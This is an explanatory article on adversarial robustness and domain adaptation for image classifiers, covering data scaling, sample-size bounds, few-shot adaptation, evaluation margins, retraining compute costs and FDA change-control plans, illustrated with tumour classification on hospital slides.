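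Robust accuracy has risen from 47% to 74% in a few years. Larger networks and better methods account for some of the rise, but a shortage of training images seems to have caused a large part of the original failure, since the attacks and their budget of 8 are much the same as before.

### How much further can this go?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their fits that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network used. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but even a large error would leave human performance out of practical reach for this method.

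The plateau may partly reflect a fault in the test. An attack that changes every pixel by up to 8 shades can sometimes make a small, blurry picture of a horse unrecognisable to people. To see how often this happens, three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence.

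By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In some the object had become unclear, but in 39% of them most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The panel was small and not very independent, since all three members came from the team that built the network. The estimate of human performance also assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. Still, the problem is probably real, and more data can't fix it. Early results suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images, so some training images would have the wrong labels.

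The CIFAR-10 record has barely changed since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, also ranks it first. A modified version of the network, called MeanSparse, scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) cites it as the most robust model. But a stronger attack reduces its robust accuracy to 73.1%, just below the original network's.

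Robustness is much lower on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many images. The top model on RobustBench reaches 42.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, using 50 million generated images. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation budget of 4, the 30 robust models that Bunzel compares average 46.7% robust accuracy and 73.1% clean accuracy.

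Bunzel also finds that these models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 would be expected if robust models had too few examples of each class, but it is only weak evidence of this because CIFAR-100's classes are also harder to tell apart.

### Does ordinary pretraining data help?

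Models pretrained on enormous numbers of images might be robust without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Almost none were adversarially trained. The tests included colour changes, shapes drawn over the image, ordinary corruptions and changes of artistic style. These are closer to natural shifts than to the attacks above, because they did not use the model's gradients to find the worst change to each image.

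Models trained on ten times as much data were fooled less often, by 3.2 percentage points on average, but larger datasets usually go with larger models. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times the data accounted for only 0.5 points, while ten times the weights accounted for 12.5. With 36 models that also differ in design, the two effects are hard to separate cleanly. One model trained on 142 million carefully selected images did better than others trained on about 155 times as many, so the choice of images probably matters more than the number.

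Zimmerli and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more directly relevant to staining. They fine-tuned an ordinary network on images covered with coloured geometric patterns. The network then performed well on patterns of other shapes and sizes, but poorly on patterns in new colours. More images with the old colours seem unlikely to fix this.

### Do generated images replace real ones?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, using most of them only once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy on real test photographs, slightly above the previous record, so adversarial training evidently doesn't require real images. But the generators had to learn from real images. RobustBench lists the record-holding network as using no extra data apart from generated images, which suggests the generators learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

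It is a little odd that generated data helps. In the example with 10,000 features, an engineer could estimate the class averages from one labelled patch and then generate a million new patches around that estimate, but averaging them would only return the original estimate, including its noise. Generated data can help only if the generator has learned something from the real images that adversarial training would not have learned, or if its design contains useful assumptions about what images look like.

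Both may be true on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on the photographs alone makes the network memorise them, while a good generator produces plausible variations that are much harder to memorise. The results on image quality are consistent with this. Under the formula above, unlimited images from one of the best generators would leave a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.48 for unlimited perfect images. An alternative formula gives 0.55 and 0.52, so the size of the difference is uncertain. With the worst generator, additional images stopped helping far sooner.

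Much of the real data is therefore needed to train the generator instead. This can still be useful, since one generator, or one set of generated images, can serve many training runs. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, used a million images that another team had already released. The approach is less useful to a hospital with only a few slides, because a generator trained on them would be short of data too. The hospital could start from a generator trained on slides from elsewhere, but the real data would then come from other hospitals.

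Generated images are also limited by the data used to train the generator. A generator trained on slides from three hospitals can produce millions of new patches, but most will have stains like those in the original slides. Adversarial training on these patches may make a classifier much harder to attack on images from those hospitals without improving its accuracy on images from a new one.

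## How little target data is too little for domain adaptation?

The minimum depends on the method and on what is missing. Vanchhay and colleagues needed only ten unlabelled slides to subtract a new hospital's average features, and some methods gain a lot from one label per class. Some adaptation problems, however, provably require an enormous number of source and target examples in total. A team can also have enough target data to adapt a model but far too little to test whether the adaptation worked.

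### Too few unlabelled inputs

In some problems, a few unlabelled target inputs can be enough for adaptation when source data alone is not. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that any algorithm needs some target data if the classifier has to come from a fixed set. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example that also works in one dimension. Suppose inputs can be −1, 0 or 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and the classifier has to be a single cut-off, which can't get all three right. The source contains all three values, but half the target inputs are 0 and the other half are either all −1 or all 1. It's impossible to tell which from source data alone, so there is no way to know where to put the cut-off. Five unlabelled target inputs are enough to tell 97% of the time.

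Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that other problems are much harder. Suppose there are a million distinct patches, half of them tumour. The source draws evenly from all of them, while the target draws only from the tumour patches or only from the healthy ones, and the classifier has to give every patch the same answer. One target label would show which answer is right. Without it, an algorithm has to find a target patch that also occurs in the labelled source sample. With 1,000 patches from each domain, there are a million pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the algorithm can expect about one match.

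In general, for $n_S$ labelled source inputs, $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs and $N$ possible inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ on all such problems unless

$$n_S + n_T \;\ge\; \sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,N}$$

With a million possible inputs and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 10%, that is at least 775 examples. The divergence in this problem is zero, but $\lambda^{*}$ is 0.5, so the result is consistent with the earlier bound on target error.

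Real patches almost never repeat, so an algorithm has to assume that similar patches share a label. Even with that assumption, the number of examples needed can grow rapidly with the number of features. If every feature ranges from 0 to 1 and inputs with different labels are always at least half a unit apart, a second theorem in the survey puts the minimum at 190 examples in total with 10 features, about 46,000 with 20, and 660 billion with 50. These are worst cases, and correlations among the features of real images probably make the task far easier.

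Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David and Urner's algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target input, and trains on the rest. The number of source labels it needs depends on the complexity of the classifier, much as in ordinary training. But the number of unlabelled inputs it needs still grows with the number of boxes, which can exceed a hundred million with only ten features.

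Importance weighting has a similar requirement. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* proves a near-optimal guarantee when the number of unlabelled examples grows as a power of the number of labelled ones, with an exponent above 1. If the exponent were 1.5, 10,000 labelled examples would require about a million unlabelled ones from each domain. Estimating the importance weights accurately is harder than learning a good classifier, because a classifier can be good even when some of the weights are poor.

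Just measuring the shift, as a divergence between 0 and 2, can take a lot of data. For a linear classifier on 100 features, the survey's formula requires about 1.2 million unlabelled inputs from each domain to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true divergence is no more than 0.2 above the estimate.

In practice, engineers use much less target data, partly because simple methods estimate fewer quantities. Subtracting a hospital's average requires estimating one number per feature. CORAL requires a covariance matrix, which for 4,096 features has 8.4 million distinct entries, although Sun, Feng and Saenko estimated theirs from 2,817 target images. DANN trains a domain classifier and adjusts a whole network. This may be why DANN lowered accuracy on the small set of brain recordings while linear optimal transport raised it. A hospital with a few dozen slides would probably do better with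 a simple correction than with DANN.

### What is a target label worth?

A hospital could get 10,000 labelled patches from elsewhere or pay a pathologist to label some of its own. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) work out how the two kinds of data compare, assuming that the same classifier is best in both domains.

Their measure is the transfer exponent $\rho$. Write $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ for a classifier's excess error, meaning how much worse it does than the best available classifier on the source and the target. The exponent is the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

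$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \;\le\; C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) \qquad \text{for every } h$$

If $\rho$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, a classifier with an excess error of 1% on the source could have up to 10% on the target.

When labels are free of noise, the best achievable excess error on the target is roughly

$$\min\left\{ \left(\frac{v}{n_S}\right)^{1/\rho},\; \frac{v}{n_T} \right\}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ now both count labelled examples and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of classifiers is. For a single cut-off, $v$ is 1. With $\rho = 2$, 10,000 source labels then give an excess error of about 1%, the same as 100 target labels. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) expresses this as an effective sample size, in which $n$ source examples count as $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples. Collecting a million source labels instead of 10,000 would raise their value only from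 100 target labels to 1,000.

A small target sample can locate the cut-off between two classes as precisely as a much larger source sample if source examples are scarce near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a particular size of cell nuclei. Target patches are spread evenly around it, but the density of source patches is proportional to their distance from it. The nearest of 10,000 source patches is then about as far from the cut-off as the nearest of 100 target patches, and the other 9,999 source patches add little information about its exact position.

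The exponent can also be below 1, in which case source labels are worth more than target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of clean laboratory data as the source and noisy real-world data as the target. With $\rho = 0.5$, 100 source examples would be worth 10,000 target examples.

Because the formula takes a minimum, training on the more informative of the two datasets and discarding the other is, surprisingly, as good as any way of combining them, up to a constant factor. It is harder to know which dataset to keep. Comparing two classifiers on held-out target examples leaves an uncertainty that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n_T}$, which could waste most of the benefit of a large source sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this by choosing a classifier with low target error from among those with low source error, which doesn't require knowing $\rho$. They describe their procedures as theoretical.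 The formula also ignores constant factors, and a factor of two or three would matter a good deal to a hospital paying for labels.

If the best classifiers for the two domains differ, source data leave an error that no additional source labels can remove. The survey derives a rough rule from a bound on the target error, in which source data stop being useful once

$$n_T \;\ge\; \frac{v}{A^2}$$

where $A$ is half the divergence plus $\lambda^{*}$ plus a sampling term. For a linear classifier on 1,000 features and an $A$ of 0.25, this is about 16,000 target labels. Beyond that point, the rule gives the source examples no weight at all. It comes from minimising a loose upper bound, so the real threshold could be quite different.

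### Adapting with a few labels per class

Experiments with very few labels are more encouraging. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Motiian, Jones and colleagues presented FADA, a version of domain-adversarial training designed for as few as one labelled target image per class.

An ordinary domain classifier would have almost nothing to learn from so few target images, so FADA works with pairs. Both images in a pair can come from the source, or one can come from each domain, and the two can have the same class or different classes. This gives four kinds of pair, which a discriminator learns to tell apart. The feature extractor learns to make mixed-domain pairs look like source pairs with the same class relationship, while still classifying the images correctly. This aligns the domains class by class. With 2,000 source images and one labelled target image in each of ten classes,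 there are 2,000 mixed pairs with matching classes, although they contain only ten different target images.

Motiian and colleagues tested this on three digit datasets. MNIST and USPS are handwritten, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the target, with the number of labels per class in brackets. The last column gives the best result they list for an unsupervised method, which used all the target images without labels.

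| Source to target | Source only | Fine-tuning (1) | Fine-tuning (7) | FADA (1) | FADA (3) | FADA (7) | Best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 65.4 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 58.6 | 72.6 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.1 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 20.3 | 29.7 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 40.1 |

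Accuracy rises steeply with the first target labels and then flattens. From MNIST to USPS, the first label per class adds 24 points and the next six add about 5. FADA beats the source-only model at every label count, even one per class. Plain fine-tuning also beats that model from the first label onwards, so the labels themselves account for much of the improvement.

FADA beats the best unsupervised result with two to five labels per class, depending on the pair. That is 20 to 50 labels, whereas the unsupervised methods used thousands of unlabelled images in some cases. Most of the unsupervised results come from other publications, so differences between networks may explain part of the gap. FADA also did better on average on Office, a set of 31 kinds of object photographed in three ways. With three labels per class, it averaged 84.9%, against 73.6% for the best unsupervised method and 68.2%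 for the source-only model. But where the source-only model already reached 95.6%, unsupervised adaptation did slightly better than FADA, at 99.0% against 97.5%.

A small target sample is also easy to overfit. FADA normally uses the same feature extractor for both domains. When Motiian and colleagues gave the target domain a separate one, accuracy in adapting from USPS to MNIST with five labels per class fell from 91.1% to 84.1%.

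A fairer baseline is ordinary training on all the labelled images, both source and target. Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2019), in *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction*, compare adaptation methods with this baseline on 126 classes of DomainNet, averaging over seven pairs of styles. All the adaptation methods also used unlabelled target images.

| Method | 1 target label per class | 3 target labels per class |
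|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both domains | 40.0 | 43.4 |
| DANN | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Entropy minimisation | 29.1 | 39.8 |
| Rotation prediction with distillation | 47.2 | 50.4 |

Here DANN does slightly better than ordinary training with one label per class and slightly worse with three, so it breaks even somewhere in between, though differences this small may be noise. Entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images, does worse than ordinary training in both cases. It scores almost 11 points lower with one label per class but fewer than 4 points lower with three, perhaps because the model is then less often confident and wrong.

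The rotation method still leads by about 7 points. With one label per class it also beats ordinary training with three, so on this dataset the unlabelled images helped more than the 252 extra labels did. The digit results suggested the opposite, that a few labels could replace thousands of unlabelled images. Whether labels or unlabelled images help more seems to depend on the method at least as much as on the amount of data.

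### When source labels are scarce too

A small research group may have few labelled images from any hospital. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) varied the number of labelled source images and used target data only for testing. For the hospital slides, they trained models on about 3,000, 15,000, 30,000 or all 302,436 source patches and tested them on patches from another hospital.

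When trained on all the patches, three fine-tuning methods meant to improve robustness were 7 to 13 points more accurate at the new hospital than a simple classifier on the same network's frozen features. With about 15,000 patches, none of the three beat that classifier. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and a smaller sample presumably provides less information about how to change them.

Only one method, WiSE-FT applied to the vision-language model CLIP, helped on the slides at every sample size. WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. However, Singh and colleagues set its mixing coefficient to 1 for the slides, which in the usual notation means using only the fine-tuned weights, so the averaging may not explain the improvement.

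The choice of pretrained network also mattered. Averaged over the three smaller samples, two networks of the same size, both pretrained on ImageNet, had almost the same accuracy at the source hospitals (86.9% and 86.4%) but differed at the new hospital (84.3% and 78.8%). CLIP, which was pretrained on a much larger set of about 400 million captioned images, reached only 77.3% at the new hospital. A group with few labels therefore can't assume that the model with the most pretraining data will transfer best.

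### Missing classes and unwanted ones

A large target sample can still lack something important. Suppose 1% of a hospital's slides show a rare tumour. A random sample of 100 slides will miss it 37% of the time, and about 300 slides are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Cutting the slides into more patches does not help, because 5,000 patches from one slide still come from one patient. If the sample has no examples of the tumour, feature matching can push the source's examples towards some other tissue.

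Unlabelled data can also contain classes that aren't part of the task. Tejankar and Pirsiavash point out that the makers of popular benchmarks build their "unlabelled" target sets by selecting images of the right classes and then removing the labels. In VisDA, which tests adaptation from rendered objects to real photographs, the makers also cropped each photograph around the object of interest. Someone had to know what was in the images to do this, so the data contain a weak form of labelling that real users wouldn't have.

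Tejankar and Pirsiavash added unlabelled images from all 345 classes of DomainNet to a task with only 126 classes. The accuracy of leading methods dropped sharply, while a method that trains the model to predict an image's rotation was relatively robust. Predicting rotation makes sense for any object, whereas entropy minimisation pushes the model to be confident that an unknown object belongs to one of the known classes. A hospital's large archive of unsorted slides may therefore be less useful than its size suggests, and sorting it takes some of the expert time that unsupervised adaptation was supposed to save.

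### Can simulation replace real data?

When real examples are expensive to collect, engineers can sometimes generate synthetic ones. Tejankar and Pirsiavash note that most reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error, train in graphics simulators because they need more trials than a physical robot can perform. The simulator is then the source domain and the real world is the target.

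A simulator supplies unlimited correct labels, but it usually leaves a large shift between simulated and real data. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, FixMatch used unlabelled real photographs to raise accuracy on VisDA by almost 19 points over training on rendered images alone. Adaptation did not need labels for the real images, but it did need the images, and the benchmark had 55,000 of them. In the traffic-sign experiment with 100,000 synthetic images, results were also best when training included real photographs, a few of them labelled.

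In Hanneke and Kpotufe's terms, simulated examples might even be worth more than real ones. An engineer can generate extra cases close to the decision boundary and label them without mistakes, and both can lower the transfer exponent. But this assumes that the best classifier for simulated images is also the best for real ones. If the simulator draws cell nuclei with the wrong texture, the classifier may learn to rely on that texture, and more simulated images won't correct the mistake.

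### Too few labels to check the result

Even when adaptation works with very few labels, confirming it may take many more. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent test examples right, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, 93 examples give a margin of error of 8 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,540 examples. Many adaptation gains on real shifts are only a few points, so a hospital could easily need more labels to measure the gain than to fine-tune the model.

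Comparing two models on the same examples is more efficient, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If these make up 10% of the total, the margin for the difference is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{n}}$$

when the difference is small. A margin of 2 points then takes about 960 examples, and 93 examples give a margin of more than 6 points.

The financial news test by Tran and colleagues had 93 examples, and adding DANN to FinBERT lowered its score by the equivalent of about ten sentences. If the two models differed on only those ten, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 0.2% of the time. If they differed on 30, with 20 favouring the original and 10 favouring DANN, the figure would be about 10%. The F1 scores alone don't show which case is closer to what happened. Training adds more noise. When Tran and colleagues repeated each experiment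 on the largest backbone with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the F1 score was as high as 0.118, larger than FinBERT's apparent drop.

All of these margins assume independent examples, but patches from the same slide are not independent. Suppose 1,540 patches come from three slides and the correlation between correct answers within a slide is only 0.05. Those patches provide about as much information as 60 independent ones, so the margin at 80% accuracy is around 10 points instead of 2. Labelling a few patches on each of many slides is a much better use of a pathologist's time.

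A small labelled sample is still good at catching severe failures, such as the cases from Ben-David and colleagues in which reweighting makes every target prediction wrong. Less extreme failures also take few labels to detect. Suppose a hospital labels 30 patches from different slides and rejects the adapted model if it gets 17 or fewer right. The hospital would reject a model that is 80% accurate about 0.3% of the time, and one whose accuracy had fallen to 50% about 82% of the time.

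## What does retraining cost?

Retraining takes computing time and labels, can make the model lose abilities it already had, and requires checking the model again. Computing time is the easiest of these to measure, but it may well be the smallest burden for a model the size of a tumour classifier.

### Counting one step of adversarial training

A convenient unit of compute is the forward pass, in which the network turns a batch of images into predictions. An ordinary training step has one forward pass and one backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute, so the whole step takes about 3 units.

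Bartoldson and colleagues count a step of TRADES with a ten-step attack in the same way:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean images, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, at 2 each | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and altered images | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by 3 gives nine times the cost of an ordinary step. Reusing the clean predictions would save one forward pass.

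A simpler rule gives a different answer. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that a $K$-step attack makes training about $K+1$ times as expensive, or 11 times for ten steps. Their rule prices every attack step like an ordinary training step, at 3 units. But an attack step only needs gradients for the pixels. Skipping the gradients for the weights roughly halves the backward pass, which brings the attack step down to 2 units. Relative to an ordinary step, the cost is then

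$$\frac{2K+3}{3} \;\text{ for standard adversarial training}, \qquad \frac{2K+7}{3} \;\text{ for TRADES}$$

With ten steps, these come to 7.7 and 9. So the rule overestimates the computation for the attack and omits the extra passes in TRADES, and the two errors partly cancel.

Actual running times also depend on the software. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for adversarial training with a seven-step attack. The ratio is 6.9, compared with 5.7 from the formula and 8 from the simpler rule.

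These ratios are for a single step, and high robust accuracy also requires larger networks and far more images. Debenedetti and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU hours, an average of over 31 per model, to train 320 models on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

### Cheaper versions

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues propose, uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updates both at once. One update per image would make a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row, strengthening the changes to the pixels each time. It then divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

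With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes. Robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for training with the seven-step attack, and clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%. Repeating batches can harm training because the network goes longer without seeing the rest of the data. Shafahi and colleagues point out that if the informative images of one class all came early, the network could forget them before the end of the pass. When they repeated batches in ordinary training, small values of $m$ did little harm, but large ones lowered accuracy drastically.

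Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that adversarial training can work with a one-step attack if the attack starts from a random change within the allowed size. Researchers had largely dismissed one-step attacks because networks trained on them failed against stronger attacks. With the random start, each pass through the data takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes.

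The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. All rows use the same type of network and the same general speed-ups. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a 50-step attack with ten random starts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step attack | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |
| "Free", $m = 8$ | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| One step of size 10, random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
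| One step of size 16, random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| One step of size 8, no random start | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |

The best single-step run in this table took a little under a fifth of the time of the seven-step run but was 4.6 points less robust, although Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as just as effective as multi-step training. The gap in time is smaller if the goal is only 45% robust accuracy, which took 6 minutes with one step and 17 with seven.

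Most of the speed-up came from changes that aren't specific to adversarial training. The original seven-step code took almost 5,000 minutes on the same hardware. Reducing that to 17 minutes required a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data. Some of these changes speed up ordinary training too.

On ImageNet with a budget of 2, single-step training took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 52 for the "free" method. Robust accuracy was about 43% for both, but clean accuracy was 60.9% with single-step training and 64.4% with the "free" method. For a developer who mainly cares about ordinary inputs, losing 3.5 points of clean accuracy could matter more than saving 40 hours.

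### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0% robust accuracy are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to zero partway through training. The drop is much more abrupt than in robust overfitting.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the two collapsed networks have the highest clean accuracy in the table. Accuracy against the single-step attack used in training is even more misleading, because it often rises during the collapse.

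*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to attacks that always make changes of the same size. A network can learn to handle changes of that size without becoming stable against smaller ones. One of the paper's collapsed networks did well against single-step changes of size 6 but badly against changes of size 2, although the smaller change should be easier to withstand.

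The collapse often happens within a single pass through the data, and most single-step methods can't recover from it. Regularly running a multi-step attack on a small batch detects it, with some extra computation. Wong and colleagues used this check to stop training early, but the network they kept had clean accuracy 14 points lower than the one that collapsed.

Later single-step methods mostly avoid collapse on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues tested several of them on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, with a perturbation budget of 8. N-FGSM and AAER, two methods designed to prevent collapse, each had a robust accuracy of 1.9%. The team's own method, SORA, reached 35.5% and had higher clean accuracy than either.

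SORA compares two gradients that training already computes, one from the start of the attack and one from the weight update. If they differ, the loss surface is curved, and SORA takes smaller attack steps. On CIFAR-10 it used the largest permitted step almost throughout, while on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step size. CIFAR-10 may therefore be too easy a test for methods of this kind.

The comparison comes from SORA's developers, who gave every older method the single best settings from its original paper. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the speed of fast methods often hides how much compute their tuning takes. If a single-step run takes twice as much compute as an ordinary one, trying five settings takes slightly more than one run with a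 ten-step attack.

All of these savings apply to robustness against attacks. They don't make adversarial training any better at handling a new stain.

### One run per target, plus tuning

A single domain adaptation run takes much less compute than a run of multi-step adversarial training. Sagawa and colleagues ran more than 600 experiments for WILDS 2.0 in 7,000 GPU hours, or a little under 12 hours each on average. Most runs took less than a day on one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

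Pretraining was the exception. SwAV, the best method on the hospital slides, took about three days on four GPUs for each dataset, or 288 GPU hours, even without tuning its settings.

Costs grow because every target needs its own run, and usually several. Suppose a firm supplies a tumour classifier to 20 hospitals, and assume that:

- an ERM run takes 6 GPU hours, an adaptation run 12, a single-step adversarial run 12, and a run with TRADES and a ten-step attack 54;
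- tuning takes ten runs, followed by three repeats with the best settings, because results vary between runs;
- a GPU hour costs $2;
- adversarial training produces one model for all 20 hospitals, while adaptation produces one for each;
- the firm already has the source labels and unlabelled slides from every hospital, and tunes without labels from the new hospitals.

| Approach | Runs | GPU hours | Compute cost |
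|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one model | 13 | 78 | $156 |
| Adaptation, tuned separately for each hospital | 260 | 3,120 | $6,240 |
| Adaptation, tuned at one hospital, then one run at each of the others | 32 | 384 | $768 |
| TRADES with a ten-step attack, one model | 13 | 702 | $1,404 |
| Single-step adversarial training, one model | 13 | 156 | $312 |

With full tuning, adaptation takes 156 GPU hours per hospital, so TRADES requires less compute for five or more hospitals. If the firm reuses its settings, adaptation requires less compute than TRADES even for all 20, although settings that work at one hospital may not suit another. Running SwAV separately for each hospital would add 5,760 GPU hours.

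If one hospital changes its scanner, a domain-adapted model needs another adaptation run there. An adversarially trained model avoids a new run only if its training happened to cover the change. On most natural shifts it would also be less accurate than a model trained with ERM, so saving compute is a weak reason to choose it.

Labels cost far more than computing in this example. Comparing two models to within 2 points could take about 960 independent labelled patches per hospital, or 19,200 for all 20. If a pathologist takes one minute per patch and costs $150 an hour, labelling takes 320 hours and costs $48,000, nearly eight times the largest compute bill in the table. Collecting independent patches would cost extra.

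Using one model everywhere does not avoid this cost, because the model could still fail at any of the 20 hospitals. A much smaller check, with 30 patches per hospital, would cost about $1,500, but it would catch only severe failures.

For a much larger model, computing could easily become the main expense. The number of runs would be the same, but each run might cost thousands of times as much.

### What the model can lose

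Adapting a model to a new domain can make it worse on the old one. Sagawa and colleagues measured this trade-off on DomainNet, adapting models from photographs to sketches. The table gives each method's accuracy relative to ERM's, in percentage points.

| Method | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| DANN | −4.7 | +3.5 |
| Pseudo-Label | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| FixMatch | −1.7 | +14.3 |
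| Noisy Student | −0.5 | +3.8 |
| SwAV | −3.5 | +2.3 |

DANN lost more on photographs than it gained on sketches. The losses occurred even though all six methods trained on the labelled photographs, which were the source data. On the hospital slides, however, Noisy Student raised accuracy at the source hospitals from 90.6% to 93.2% and also improved it at the new hospital.

The loss doesn't matter if the firm keeps a separate model for each hospital, since each model only has to work at its own hospital. But if the firm keeps adapting a single model to its newest customer, the model could get worse for all the earlier ones.

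Fine-tuning on target labels alone carries a greater risk of catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses accuracy on the source data, because the loss doesn't penalize errors on those data. Mixing some source examples into the training data helps, but the firm then has to keep them, which patient privacy rules or a hospital's contract may not allow.

Fine-tuning can also damage features that the model will need for future inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with training only a new last layer, across ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the fine-tuning data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

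A tiny linear model shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are pretrained weights, both equal to 1, and $v$ is a new last layer that starts at 0. The correct answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, so the pretrained features are already perfect and only $v$ has to change, from 0 to 1. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ happens to be zero.

Training only the last layer sets $v$ to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. With the same small learning rate for both, they stop at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but $b_2$ is still 1 because no fine-tuning example involved it. Predictions are therefore 21% too low on inputs where only $x_2$ is present.

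The damage occurs because the features change while the last layer is still wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In their experiments, this scored about 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on shifted data. In the tiny model, $v$ would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change.

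Later results suggest that the amount of data also matters. Singh and colleagues compared robust fine-tuning methods on hospital slides, and these methods beat frozen features with the full training set but not with a small part of it. Frozen features are therefore a sensible default for a small dataset, but they can limit a model's performance when labels are plentiful or the pretrained features are poor.

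### Checking and approval

Retraining can change which mistakes a model makes and shift its scores, even if its average accuracy hardly changes. A triage threshold that worked before may now clear too many slides or too few. After retraining, someone has to set the threshold again and repeat the tests.

Regulation makes some of this work compulsory. In the United States, a manufacturer may have to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a significant change to an authorised medical device. For devices that use machine learning, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a set of changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

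Under the guidance, the manufacturer should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update to users. If a retrained model meets the criteria and the change stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release the model without a new submission.

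A plan of this kind removes a wait and some paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to foresee the changes and test each update. A plan that covers retraining on slides from new scanners probably wouldn't cover a new type of tumour, and the device has to stay within its intended use.

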